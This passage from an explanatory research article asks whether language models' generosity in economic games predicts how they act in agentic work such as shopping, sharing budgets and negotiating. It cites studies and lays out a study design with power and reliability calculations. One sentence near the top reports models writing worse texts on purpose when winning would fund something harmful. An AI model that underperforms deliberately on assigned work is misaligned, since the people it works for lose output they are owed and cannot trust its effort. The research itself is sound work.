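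Consequences did matter in one respect, as models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful than when nothing was at stake. *Value Leakage* also found that models' persistence in a task that earned a donation depended on who would receive the donation. Whether a preference carries over may therefore depend on which aspect of the work researchers measure.

No published study seems to link models' scores in altruism games to their conduct in markets or negotiations. Such a study would have to rule out ordinary mistakes, since an agent that overpays a seller may just have overlooked a better price. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), agents shopped on a mock website with eight products per page. GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. All three models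 in the main experiment favoured the top row, and telling an agent to ignore position didn't significantly reduce the effect.

Training for group success doesn't guarantee generous play. *Avalon-M1* (2026) rewarded a small version of its model for collective results and tested it in a public goods game as training progressed. Without punishment, the model contributed about half of its endowment at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half by step 200. Because behaviour can change this much during training, a researcher comparing games with tasks should run both on the same checkpoint.

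### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would use the games to predict specific decisions in advance. In the earlier example, an agent's chance of success falls by 20 percentage points if it gives away part of its token budget. Suppose the gift raises another agent's chance by 60 points. By the earlier formula, an agent that values both successes equally apart from the weight w should give if w is above 20/(20 + 60), or 0.25. If one model's w is 0.4 in the games and another's is 0.1, only the first should share. The researcher would then vary how much the gift changes each agent's chance of success, and check whether each model switches between giving and keeping at the point its w predicts.

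The study should include several kinds of work, such as sharing a budget, helping a colleague and negotiating a price. Each task should state who bears the loss and have a version without another party, to measure competence. The games and tasks should run in separate contexts, and some dictator games should allow taking.

The number of models matters more than the number of runs. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 between models with 80% power takes about 85 of them, and more if many come from the same developers. Unreliable measurements make the observed correlation smaller:

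observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the task)

If the game and task measures each have a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.35. Repeating each game and task with more wordings would reduce this underestimate.

Researchers should then compare game scores with predictors that are easier to obtain, including general capability, the developer's name and the model's own forecast of its behaviour. The fairest test is to fit all the predictors on models from some developers and check their predictions on models from other developers. If a few trial runs of the real task predict later runs better than the whole battery of games does, a company should use the trial runs.

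Researchers could test whether generosity in games and at work has a common cause by training copies of one open model to give more or less in dictator games, then observing them in the other tasks. If the cause is shared, the copies' behaviour should also change in the tasks they weren't trained on.

Finally, the study should follow successive versions of the same models. Game behaviour could predict how different developers' models compare at work without predicting how a model's work behaviour changes from one version to the next. A company could then use the games to choose between developers, but would still have to test every upgrade on the work itself.
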